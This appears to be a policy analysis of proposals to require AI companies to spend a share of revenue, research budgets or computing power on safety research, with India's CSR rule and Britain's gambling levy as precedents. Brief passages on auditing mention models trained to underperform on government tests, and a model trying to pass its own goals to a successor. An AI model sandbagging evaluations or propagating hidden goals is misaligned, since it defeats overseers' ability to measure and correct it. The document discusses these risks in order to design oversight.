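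Safety's share is somewhat higher when measured by papers or staff. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a columnist asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to count safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources. Glass.ai found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%. Three of the companies said the estimate was too low but would not supply their own. Anthropic objected that its safety work was spread across all its key teams.

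The best figure so far for safety's share of AI research came from Anthropic in September 2026. The company said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Reuters). Anthropic called the figure conservative because it had classified work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally. But the figure covers a single week, and Anthropic classified the work itself. Anthropic also presents itself as the safety-first lab, so its figure is a poor guide to what its competitors do.

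Anthropic's stock market filing in October gave much more detail on computing costs, but the published breakdowns have no separate line for safety. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% went to serving paying customers, and at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

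### One per cent of Anthropic's revenue

A spending floor based on revenue could require large sums, even if it sounds modest next to a third of research budgets. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so a 1% floor would have required about $170 million from one company in one quarter. That is around twice the British institute's yearly budget and 17 times the American centre's.

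A 1% floor would probably not change what Anthropic does, however. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure that quarter at nearly $10 billion. If research and internal use again took about 66% of that, and 6% of that share went to safety, the computing for safety work alone cost a little under $400 million. The estimate is rough because the July week may not have been typical and some internal use is not research. Even so, Anthropic could have halved its safety computing and still met the floor. A third of the same research spending would be about $2.2 billion, or 13% of revenue.

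The $170 million would matter much more as a levy, which could pay for independent testing on a scale that neither government has financed.

### A share of what?

Revenue is the easiest base to check, since large companies' auditors already verify it. But it can be a poor guide to how much risky research a company does. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the Financial Times verified, showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. A floor of 1% of revenue would have required about $131 million of safety spending, or 0.4% of its costs. Revenue can also change much faster than research. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its computing costs rose less than fourfold.

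Companies like Google raise another difficulty because most of their revenue comes from businesses other than AI. Lawmakers would have to either charge them on advertising sales or work out how much of their income comes from AI. A company that trained a powerful model and kept it for its own use might also owe very little on that model.

Profit would be a worse base for the requirement. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, so it would have owed nothing despite spending heavily on research. Anthropic's result for the first half of 2026 depends on which measure the law uses. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives a net loss of $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge on instruments that convert into shares. The operating loss was only $693 million, and thezvi puts cash flow at positive $3.9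 billion.

A safety spending requirement set as a share of the research budget comes closest to what Bengio and colleagues asked for, and it applies to companies with nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, has raised $8 billion, according to *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026). The company describes itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", so a minimum based on revenue would presumably require nothing from it until that product exists.

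The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), a proposed ballot initiative, dealt with this problem by charging companies up to 0.5% of their California revenue and charging those without revenue according to their AI research spending in the state. Payments would have been capped at $20 million a year per company, which a company paying the full rate would reach at $4 billion of California revenue. The money would have funded a state commission, and the initiative set no minimum for companies' own safety work.

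If the safety floor is a share of research spending, a company can lower it by classifying costs as something else. Anthropic's research figure includes the cost of running its own models for staff, and the company could argue that much of this is ordinary office expense. American companies have a reason to report high research spending because they can claim a tax credit on it. If the floor used the same definition of research, a company that reported less research to lower its floor would also reduce its tax credit.

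Hinton and OpenAI both defined the safety share as a fraction of computing power. Chips are easier to count than research, but the total includes chips that serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing about equally between research and users in 2025. If the users' half stayed the same, a third of all computing would have been two-thirds of the research half. Hinton's third is therefore a much heavier demand than the third of research budgets in the *Science* paper, which he also signed. A share of computing power also leaves out salaries, which matter for safety work that needs people more than chips.

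### Relabelling ordinary work

Much AI research makes a model both safer and easier to sell, so a company required to spend a third of its AI research budget on safety would have a strong incentive to classify ordinary product work as safety research.

Whether a lab meets a one-third requirement can depend more on how it counts safety research than on what research it does. Suppose a lab uses 6% of its research computing for work that is plainly about safety and 30% for work that serves safety and capability equally. It would report 6% under Anthropic's rule, 21% if it counted half of the mixed work, and 36% if it counted all of it. Only the last figure passes the one-third mark, though the lab uses its computing the same way in all three cases.

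The law could impose Anthropic's strict rule on every company. That would make it harder for companies to inflate their figures, but it would not count research that makes a model both safer and more useful, which is the research companies are most likely to adopt. The law could instead require companies to publish the work they count, so that outside researchers can judge it, or replace the spending minimum with a levy paid into a fund whose managers choose the projects.

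*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) suggests that separating safety work from capability work also matters for choosing the percentage. Gan, an economist, modelled a regulator that must fix a company's safety share before knowing how well safety research works. In the ten cases where safety work did not also advance capabilities, the chance of catastrophe stayed within 0.28 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve. When safety work did advance capabilities, the gap reached 5.9 points in the main case. Slower progress was then less of a drawback, and the regulator could have required a larger share. These numbers rest on assumed levels of risk, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if nothing changes, so they are useful only for comparing rules.

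### Money without results

A company could meet the spending minimum in good faith and still learn nothing useful. Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the main problems in time, but they argue for spending more because researchers have done comparatively little on many of them. The experience of OpenAI's team gives their argument some support. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said a shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

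Skilled people may be scarcer than chips. If the Glass.ai count is roughly right, a third of the staff at the four companies would be about 3,700 people, ten times the number now working on safety. Companies would have to retrain many capabilities researchers, which would slow capability research. Some supporters of a spending floor would welcome that, but most companies would not.

A flat percentage may also be poorly timed. In Gan's model, raising safety's share of computing from 5% to a constant 14.8% lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Spending more at the beginning, at the same cost to customers, lowered it to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later. The best schedule devoted more than a third of computing to safety at first and reduced the share in steps. A law could copy this by setting a high floor that falls over time, though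 legislators would have to judge when the early period had ended.

### Floors that become ceilings

A company that spends more on safety than the law requires may treat the minimum as permission to cut back. Under a 1% revenue floor, Anthropic would be spending more than twice the minimum, and shareholders might ask why, especially if its competitors spent only what the law required. Mandatory spending rules in other industries provide some evidence on how often companies settle at the minimum.

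A floor of one third would largely remove this risk, since no company appears to be near that level. But it would increase the pressure to relabel other work as safety, because a company at 6% would need more than five times as much safety work. A high floor would change a great deal if companies met it honestly, but they are more likely to do so with a low floor, which would change little. A floor that rises in stages from each company's present share might avoid some of both problems if the starting figures were sound. It would also penalise the companies that already do the most, unless the law set a common target for all.

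### Who checks the accounts

Financial auditors could confirm a company's total AI research spending, as they do its revenue, but could not easily confirm how much of it went to safety. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether customers are training or running models, but that separating safety research from capability research is harder. That would require looking at individual projects, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

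The closest precedent for an audit of safety spending is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had unusual access to internal evidence and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that this had happened. An audit of safety spending would involve the same kind of confidential information, so the public would probably learn the percentage spent on safety but not which projects it funded.

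A regulator with enough technical staff, or outside specialists, could read a company's full records in confidence, as tax inspectors do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would monitor figures such as how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic is offering this access voluntarily, so a law that relied on such evaluators to check compliance with a minimum level of safety spending would have to give them a legal right to remain in the company.

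## Proposals to reserve a share of computing power for published safety research

A law that reserves computing power for safety research has the same relabelling problem as a law that requires safety spending, because somebody still has to decide which projects count as safety. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of runaway AI progress, proposed a way to avoid most of those decisions. Under its plan, *How to pace the US frontier*, a company could count a project towards its safety share as long as it published the code and results.

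The group wrote the plan in about a week and calls it tentative. The group was responding to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. The signers worried that companies would soon have AI models do their AI research, and that capabilities could then advance too fast for anyone to make them safe.

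### Seventy, twenty-five and five

Once a company's AI could fully automate software engineering, the government would set limits on how the company divides its computing power. At least 70% would go to running models (inference) for outside customers. At least 25% would go to safety research that the company publishes or be donated to outside safety non-profits. That leaves at most 5% for capability research, including training new models, running experiments and using AI models as researchers. The shares apply to the company's current total, so they would not shrink as the company grew, whereas OpenAI's 20% pledge did.

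The change would require Anthropic to cut the share of its computing that goes to its own research and internal use from about two-thirds, measured by spending, to 30%, and to at least double the share that goes to outside users.

The customer share lets companies keep earning money while they do less capability research. The customer share alone would slow progress, and the AI Futures Project adds the safety share so that some of the freed computing power is used to make models safer. Companies could get around the limit on capability research, however, if an outside firm used their models to produce training data and sold it back to them. Companies would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data, and not to train on customers' data or on records of how customers used their models.

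The group's members give median estimates from 2027 to 2030 for when AI will reach the software milestone. They want the government to pilot a safety share of 5% to 20% before then, partly because nobody has worked out the details of publication. They would also keep a simpler rule ready for an emergency, under which the government could temporarily pause training by setting the customer share at 100%. The floors would then allow training to resume. Another option would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

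### Publishing instead of classifying

The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate safety research from capability research, so its plan relies on the company's incentives. If a company spent $100 million of its safety computing on a better training method, it would pay the whole cost, and its competitors would get the method free when the results were published. The company would do better to develop the method within the 5% of its computing reserved for unpublished research and use the safety share for something else. Outsiders could also spot flagrant abuses.

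This incentive is weaker when the results help only the company that produced them, such as when the work is tuned to its own model. Publication also doesn't make the research good. A company could meet the minimum with large, dull experiments that nobody would want to copy, and auditors who checked only for publication would have no reason to object.

Genuine safety research can also advance capabilities. In its own modelling, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% safety share would speed up capabilities as much as devoting another 5% of the company's computing to capability research. The effective share for capability research would then be 10%, twice what the rule appears to allow.

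Publishing everything would make the safety research less useful. If a company had to release all its code and every intermediate result, it might keep its best production code and algorithms out of its safety experiments to hide them from competitors. Its researchers would then be studying models unlike the ones it sells. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a floor of about 5% of computing power, low enough to be tolerable even if companies in effect spent all of it on capability research. Companies would publish their results and code by default, with exceptions agreed beforehand for some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold more, and the auditors would have to make sure that any capability advance was still published. The government would adjust these rules until the work seemed to produce safety progress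 without too much capability progress, and then raise the floor, perhaps to 25%.

The exceptions to publication require some of the judgment that publication was supposed to replace, because an auditor cannot decide whether a company may withhold code without knowing whether it contains a capability advance. That is still a smaller job than classifying every project. The AI Futures Project also takes seriously a version without publication, in which auditors would confirm that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from any capability insights. The government would then adjust the floor based on that estimate.

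In *total research transparency would be nice* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), an evaluator at METR makes a broader case for openness. METR had spent months on a report about the risk that AI companies lose control of their models. It had to show in advance how each question related to that risk, so it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could see and discuss them all. When a wider circle of experts saw the material, they raised many points the team had not considered. If companies published their research, outsiders would not need to know beforehand what to ask, and researchers at competing companies could call out violations.

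The evaluator accepts that opening up all AI research would destroy extremely valuable trade secrets and give away much of the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project favours this mainly as part of an international agreement. For a purely American law, it would require publication only of the research done with the safety share.

### What auditors would still have to see

Publishing safety research leaves at least three-quarters of a company's computing out of public view, so auditors would need access to the company itself. They would check that computing reported as inference served outside customers, and that nobody trained models on those customers' data. They would also need complete records of the safety projects to compare with what the company published.

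To learn whether the floors were slowing progress, the auditors would have to test the company's unreleased models. A company might train a model to do badly on those tests so that the government would not tighten the floors. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by training the model further on the tested skills and by using AI to search the company's research records for signs that the model had been trained to do badly.

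The group wants auditors to have the access of a privileged employee, though it thinks whistleblower interviews might be enough if the penalties were harsh. The closest existing example is METR's work inside Anthropic, which Anthropic can end. Readers who commented on the AI Futures Project post argued that a company might cooperate until an audit threatened to constrain its training, whereas bank examiners have a legal right of entry. Dario Amodei's outline for AI legislation, published on 30 November 2026, includes embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Even with a legal right of entry, finding enough qualified auditors would still be a problem, as it is in Illinois.

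One commenter also pointed out that no federal statute mentions how AI companies allocate their computing power. That casts doubt on the group's view that the government could require a slowdown today with little preparation. The Fable order showed that officials can use an older law to stop a model, but using such a law to control how a company divides its computing power for years would stretch that law much further.

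### Why the plan's authors would prefer a risk limit

The AI Futures Project regards fixed shares as a stopgap and would ideally limit the risk that each company creates. Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible loss of control over AI. The government would average the estimates and require companies to keep this risk below a maximum, such as 1% a month.

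The 1% limit is very loose. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the combined chance of disaster would be about 42%. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group arrived at 1% by asking what the United States could achieve alone without falling behind China.

The group prefers a risk limit partly because a constant share adds most of the extra months while models are still fairly weak. Time is worth more later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the models are good enough to help with safety research. A constant share also rewards a company only for going slower. If a company caught its model trying to pass on its own goals to the next model, the right response would be to switch it off until engineers had a fix. A risk limit would give the company a reason to do that, and to pay for closer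 monitoring or choose a safer but less efficient design.

But a risk limit relies heavily on the assessors. METR's published assessments contain none of the numerical estimates that the limit needs, and companies would press the assessors to find their models safe. A hostile government could also use vague judgments about risk to punish a company it disliked. Required shares of computing power would be the same for every company, and violations would be easier to prove. That is a considerable advantage after the Fable order, which left developers guessing what the government would allow.

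### Who should give up computing power

Extra computing for safety has to come from either customers or capability research. The AI Futures plan would cut capability research and give customers more. Gan's model compares the two sources, using the AI Futures Project's example for several of its main numbers. It divides a company's computing into three shares that add up to one:

*x* + *s* + *i* = 1

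Here *x*, *s* and *i* are the shares of the company's computing power that go to capability research, safety research and inference for customers. They begin at 50%, 5% and 45%, and the company's total computing power doubles every six months. The model covers a "takeoff" period, from when AI automates software engineering to when it beats top human experts at almost everything. If the company keeps its starting shares, takeoff lasts 18 months.

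Capability research speeds up with the square root of the computing it gets, and better models also make it faster. Cutting its share in half therefore slows it by about 30%. With a constant research share, the length of takeoff in months, *T*, follows from

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 ÷ √(*x* ÷ 50%)

Halving *x* to 25% stretches takeoff from 18 months to about 22. The delay is fairly short because the company keeps adding chips.

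Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which grows each month by

0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(*s* ÷ 5%)]

The first half in the brackets represents what the company learns without dedicated computing, for instance by studying models already in use. The second half depends on the safety share, with diminishing returns. Doubling that share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, roughly the chance that it happens in a given month, is

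(*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × *e*^(−*S*)

The term *h* is the risk of spending another month with models of a given capability, and *k* is the risk of making them more capable. Both rise as models improve. Adding 0.69 to the stock of knowledge, *S*, halves all later hazard. The total hazard over takeoff is *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). At the starting shares, *H* is 1.39, so the chance is 75%.

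A regulator then chooses the shares that make *H* as small as possible, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during takeoff, or about two months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a foreign rival overtake the company.

The schedule that does most of its safety work early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. It takes all the extra computing for safety from customers, so capability research keeps its half and is not delayed. Safety's share falls back to 5% by the time models are halfway to the end point. Customers also lose less when the safety work is done early, because the company then has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead, the same approach lowers it to 14%. Letting the regulator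 cut capability research as well lowers the 51% figure by less than one percentage point.

Whether capability research should give up some of its chips for safety research depends on what happens to those chips after takeoff. Gan assumes that the company no longer needs capability research once takeoff ends. If customers can use all the freed chips, their share rises to 95%, and any delay postpones that gain. If they cannot use more than their original 45%, delay does them little harm. Taking one percentage point from capability research delays the end of takeoff by about three days, but it also gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each advance, so it reduces total hazard by 25% more than taking the point from customers.

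The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5% after takeoff. If customers could use more than that, taking the extra computing from them would be the cheaper way to reduce risk. If they could use less, capability research should give up some of its share. The break-even point changes a good deal with the assumptions, as these results from Gan show:

| Change to the assumptions | Break-even customer share |
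|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of computing | 97.4% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of computing | 46.6% |
| Three-quarters of safety learning, instead of half, needs no dedicated computing | 75.2% |
| Extra computing loses its value to customers much faster | 239.9% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of their services instead of 11.5% | 106.5% |
| Takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 60.9% |

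A higher figure strengthens the case for cutting capability research, and a figure above 100% means it should be cut however much computing power customers can use. Gan's model favours cutting research when it takes more than 64% of computing spending. Judging by its accounts, Anthropic may be above that level, since at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. However, the 73% includes free users, staff use and some safety work, so the research share could be below 64%.

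The starting risks of 75% and 25% are judgments rather than measurements, and the AI Futures Project offered the 75% figure only "for the sake of example". The group also estimated that good regulation might lower the risk to 40%. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause would have this effect and set the productivity of safety research to match. If safety research were a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers were the same, the chance of catastrophe would be 98% at the starting shares and 97% with a constant safety share of 14.5%. It is also unclear who should pay, because the break-even point varies so much.

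### Moving computing only after a warning

In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes preparing to redirect computing power but not doing so yet. The government and companies would first agree which kinds of automated AI research would be dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff from that research to serving customers and developing new applications, to safety research, or to protecting society, for example by fixing vulnerable software.

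The report gives examples of possible thresholds without endorsing any. One is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. Another is AI helping someone make an effective biological weapon with cheap, commercially available equipment. A threshold could also depend on how fast models are improving or how much harm misbehaving models have already done.

This approach could appeal to people who disagree about how fast AI will advance, because someone who expects no sudden acceleration can accept a rule that takes effect only if one occurs. The evidence is mixed. In 2026, Anthropic's own benchmarks showed faster progress with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent measurements up to August showed no recent speed-up.

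The weakness of a conditional requirement is that someone has to notice in time that a company has crossed the threshold. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached a milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones. A government that had promised to act might also change its mind. The Institute for Progress would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation draft the guidelines, and wants Congress to raise the center's budget from about $10 million to at least $84 million a year. So a conditional requirement may cost companies nothing for years, but the government would need the capable testing body that spending rules and required outside experts are meant to make unnecessary.

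### Foreign rivals

An American floor would impose costs on American companies but not on Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped altogether, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. By that reasoning, a slowdown in the United States would also slow China. The group adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a foreign state, so racing ahead might soon give China the same capabilities. If China came close to overtaking the United States, the government could relax the floors.

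The 70, 25 and 5 rule leaves only 5% of computing for capability research. At that share, Gan's formula gives a takeoff of about 33 months, 15 months longer than at the starting shares. That delay exceeds the 12-month limit. If a fifth of the safety computing effectively advanced capabilities too, as the AI Futures Project assumes, takeoff would last about 28 months. The delay would then be within the limit and tolerable abroad, partly because the plan would be less effective.

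The Institute for Progress would first lengthen the American lead over China. It estimates that tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, together with measures against copying, could in the best case extend the lead from about eight months to more than two years. Publishing safety research would tend to shorten it, since Chinese companies could read the research too. The effect is small for a method of detecting deception in models and larger for a method that also makes them more capable.

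An agreement with China would remove much of this difficulty, but each country would need a way to check the other's computers. The Institute for Progress describes power meters that could help tell training from inference, because training tends to draw electricity in large, coordinated peaks. A company might be able to disguise one as the other at some cost. Meters could help check a customer share, but they could not show whether a training run served safety. The institute says a rule allowing one kind of training only when it aims to make models better aligned with human intentions "may be impossible to verify in principle". By its count, barely 50 people in the world work on such verification technology.

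## Mandatory spending shares in other industries: India's 2% rule and Britain's gambling levy

Since April 2014, Indian law has called for large companies to spend 2% of their profits on social causes of their choice. Since April 2025, Britain has charged gambling companies a percentage of their takings, and public bodies decide how to spend the money.

### India's 2% rule

India was the first country to set a share of profits for companies to spend on social causes, known as corporate social responsibility (CSR). Section 135 of the Companies Act 2013, according to the updated text on TaxGuru, an Indian tax and company-law site, applies to any company that in the previous financial year had a net profit of at least 50 million rupees, sales of at least 10 billion or net worth of at least 5 billion. In 2016 those sums were about $770,000, $154 million and $77 million. The profit test covers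 the most companies because its threshold is close to the median firm's profit.

A company that meets any of the tests owes 2% of its average pre-tax profit in India over the last three years. *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) describes the list of acceptable causes as very broad. It includes education, health, the environment, the arts and technology incubators at public universities. The company cannot count staff benefits, political donations, work outside India or money it would have spent in the normal course of business. TaxGuru also lists marketing among the exclusions.

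These exclusions would be harder to apply to AI safety research than to charity. A clinic built by a cement maker is clearly separate from its business, but AI safety research often also improves the company's product.

The company mostly checks itself. A committee of directors, at least one of them normally independent, writes a CSR policy, recommends how much to spend and monitors the results. The board publishes the policy and must ensure that the company follows it. Companies with large projects must also commission independent assessments of what those projects achieved. Dharmapala and Khanna could not tell from the section's wording who was meant to enforce it, and assumed it was the Ministry of Corporate Affairs.

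The 2% rule began as "comply or explain", so a company could spend less if it gave its reasons. A company that did neither faced a fine of 10,000 rupees, about $150, plus 1,000 rupees for each further day. Dharmapala and Khanna read the first-year reports of 53 of the largest companies. About a third had spent 2% or more, and nearly all the others had explained why not. Many wrote that the rule was new or that they had struggled to find worthy causes in time.

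Since January 2021, Indian companies can no longer explain a shortfall instead of spending the money. They must pay any unspent money into a government-listed fund within six months of the end of the year, so the spending requirement is backed by a levy. If the money is for a project still under way, they put it in a special bank account and have three years to spend it. A company that fails to transfer the money faces a penalty of twice the amount owed, up to 10 million rupees (a little over $100,000), and the responsible officers face smaller penalties. Parliament voted in 2019 for prison terms of up to three years, but the government never brought them into force.

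### What Indian companies did

Dharmapala and Khanna studied the first year of the rule, when companies could still explain instead of paying. They compared companies that met the thresholds with companies that did not, using accounts from nearly 4,000 firms between 2012 and 2015. The share of firms reporting any CSR spending rose by about 33 percentage points more among firms the law covered than among the others. Most firms had not had to disclose such spending before, and the study counted missing figures as zero, so part of the rise may be old spending reported for the first time.

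The evidence is cleaner for the 100 largest companies, because India's securities regulator required them to disclose CSR spending a year early. Dharmapala and Khanna found complete figures for 55 of them that made a profit in both years.

| Spending before the rule | Companies | Share of profit, 2014 | Share of profit, 2015 | Total, 2014 (rupees) | Total, 2015 (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
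| Below 2% | 45 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 billion | 22.6 billion |
| 2% or more | 10 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 billion | 13.0 billion |

Total spending rose by about 5 billion rupees, or 16%. But the ten generous companies cut their spending by 3.4 billion, which offset 40% of the others' increase. The companies' spending shares varied widely in 2014, but a year later many were almost exactly 2%.

The law looks like a better explanation for the cuts than the tendency of companies that spend unusually much in one year to spend less in the next. Dharmapala and Khanna tested this by looking at companies that started between 1% and 2%, which was already above the typical level. A drift back towards the average would have lowered these companies' spending, but it rose by about 0.4 percentage points of profit. However, the sample contains only ten high spenders observed over one year, with no large companies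 outside the law to compare them with.

Dharmapala and Khanna suggest that the generous companies may have spent heavily to stand out. Once everyone was spending 2%, standing out cost more, and some may have decided it was no longer worth it. Managers may also have come to see 2% as the normal amount. Either could happen in AI. A developer that advertises itself as the careful one gains less from spending 6% of its research computing on safety if the law has brought its rivals up to 5%.

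There are also signs that companies paid for CSR by cutting similar spending. Those covered by the rule became less likely to spend anything on advertising, which brings much the same goodwill. The effect was about as large among smaller firms but not statistically significant. A company that drops an advertising campaign to pay for a school has still paid for the school, so this is weaker evidence of relabelling than it may seem. An AI developer could similarly meet a safety floor by cutting work that served a similar purpose but fell outside the legal definition, such as customer support for people whom a chatbot has harmed.

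Investors treated the rule as a cost. Dharmapala and Khanna looked at share prices around 6 August 2010, when news broke that the government planned a compulsory 2%, and compared firms just above the profit threshold with firms just below it. In their simple model, a company that previously spent nothing on CSR and gains nothing from it changes in value by

Δ*V* = −*x* − *k*

where *x* is the required spending and *k* is the cost of complying, such as consultants' fees and directors' time. The companies just above the line lost 2.6% to 3.3% of their value, more than the 2% they would have to spend. A rough separate estimate put the compliance costs at about 1% of value. *Who Benefits from Mandatory CSR?*, a later study, also found that the rule lowered companies' value on average. Profitable firms and makers of everyday consumer goods that had already chosen to spend on CSR benefited from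 it, while industrial firms and those with high capital spending lost from the mandate.

These results measure the cost to companies, and Dharmapala and Khanna warn against reading them as evidence about the spending's social value. A clinic can be worth building even if shareholders gain nothing from it. But the studies also do not show that the extra money was well spent. If the government judged a minimum safety spending rule by the dollars spent, it would likewise not know whether the money improved safety.

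### Britain's gambling levy

Before 2025, Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, required every company it licensed to give something each year to research, education or treatment for gambling harm, but it had no power to set the amount. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Consultation on the structure, distribution and governance of the statutory levy* (2023) reports that contributions varied widely and that some recipients had no clear link to gambling harm. In 2019 the biggest operators promised to raise their donations from 0.1% to 1% of their takings over four years. Total donations grew from around £10 million in 2019 to more than £53 million in 2022/23, of which over £46 million went to one charity, GambleAware, which commissioned treatment and research.

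From April 2022, NHS England, which runs England's health service, refused GambleAware's £1.2 million a year for specialist clinics because it was uneasy about voluntary funding from the industry. The industry's trade body then offered to extend the 1% rate to all its online members, but ministers chose to impose a compulsory levy. Parliament had given ministers that power in 2005, but no government had used it.

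The levy took effect on 6 April 2025. Companies pay a percentage of their gross gambling yield, meaning the stakes they take minus the winnings they pay out, and the rate depends on the type of licence:

| Type of operator | Rate |
|---|---|
| Online gambling, gambling software | 1.1% |
| Casinos, betting shops | 0.5% |
| Racecourse bookmakers, bingo halls, adult arcades | 0.2% |
| Family arcades, pool betting, machine suppliers | 0.1% |

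Charity lotteries pay 0.1% of what they keep after prizes and good causes. The National Lottery is exempt because it has its own legal framework and already pays towards good causes. According to DCMS's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024), the online rate is higher because problem gambling is more common with some online products and because shops and casinos cost more to run. An early plan to exempt companies with takings below £500,000 would have exempted about 80% of licence holders, so the government exempted only those whose bill would be £10 or less.

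The levy's online rate is slightly above the 1% that the biggest operators had promised, so those operators had little room to cut back as India's most generous companies did. But their betting shops now owe only 0.5%.

The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, more than the £90 million to £100 million a year DCMS had expected and more than double what voluntary contributions raised in 2022/23. According to DCMS's *Statutory gambling levy*, half the money goes to treatment, which NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments commission. Another 30% goes to prevention, which a health department office, the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), leads in England. Research gets the remaining 20%.

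UK Research and Innovation, which distributes most public research money, commissions most of the research funded by the levy. A small part of the research budget goes to the Gambling Commission to study its own questions. The research share for 2025/26 was £22.1 million, according to Innovate UK's *UK's largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*. It paid for a new centre led by four universities, 19 research partnerships and 32 quick reviews of existing evidence.

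### Complaints about the levy

Much of the criticism concerns who gets the money. LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), an opinion piece, complained that OHID had rejected independent charities on unspecified grounds of eligibility or due diligence, while approving older charities with healthy reserves built up over years of industry funding. A levy can take the choice of recipients away from companies and still favour the organisations they used to fund, because those organisations have the accounts and track record that a grant office looks for. OHID has since widened its list, adding seven recipients to the prevention fund in November 2026 to bring the total to 40 (Tupikova, *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*, 2026).

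Researchers on both sides of the dispute over the industry's role have complained. The Italian trade site PressGiochi's *UK, l'industria non deve finanziare la ricerca sul gioco patologico!* (2025) summarised, and scoffed at, a *British Medical Journal* article expressing concern that UKRI would let people from the industry co-lead projects. A Liverpool University researcher writing in Racing Post's *Get ready for a tidal wave of junk science* objected that £10 million had gone to a centre whose head, Heather Wardle, holds strong views against gambling. Both complaints rest on the premise that the choice of researcher can shape the findings. Moving the money into public hands did not settle that argument, but the body now responsible must defend its choices in public.

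The change was also disruptive. GambleAware closed, and NHS England, which took over treatment funding, is being dismantled (SBC News, 2026). Companies had to pay by October 2025, but charities were still waiting for the permanent arrangement in March 2026, when the government set up a temporary fund for them (Civil Society, *Short-term fund 'rapidly' set up after gambling levy raises £120m*, 2026).

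When some consultation respondents asked how ministers had arrived at £90 million to £100 million, DCMS said it had looked at the cost of comparable health services because there was too little evidence on gambling harm to calculate the need. It also could not estimate how much any given project would reduce harm. Lawmakers setting an AI levy would have much the same problem. They could also plan a formal review, though a two-year deadline would be safer for AI than Britain's five years.

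### Keeping the money or paying it in

Dharmapala and Khanna compare India's rule to a 2% tax that the company spends itself. They see some advantages over an ordinary tax. A company that wants credit for its good works has a reason to find effective ones, it may know things about local projects that officials do not, and some governments waste or steal the money they collect.

Letting an AI developer spend its own quota has one advantage over a levy, because the developer's staff know its models best and can study them before release. A university team with a levy grant cannot examine an unreleased model unless the company allows it. The British dispute about co-leaders from industry arose from the same problem, because UKRI wanted the data that gambling companies hold on their players. A levy would therefore need to come with a legal right of access for the researchers it funds.

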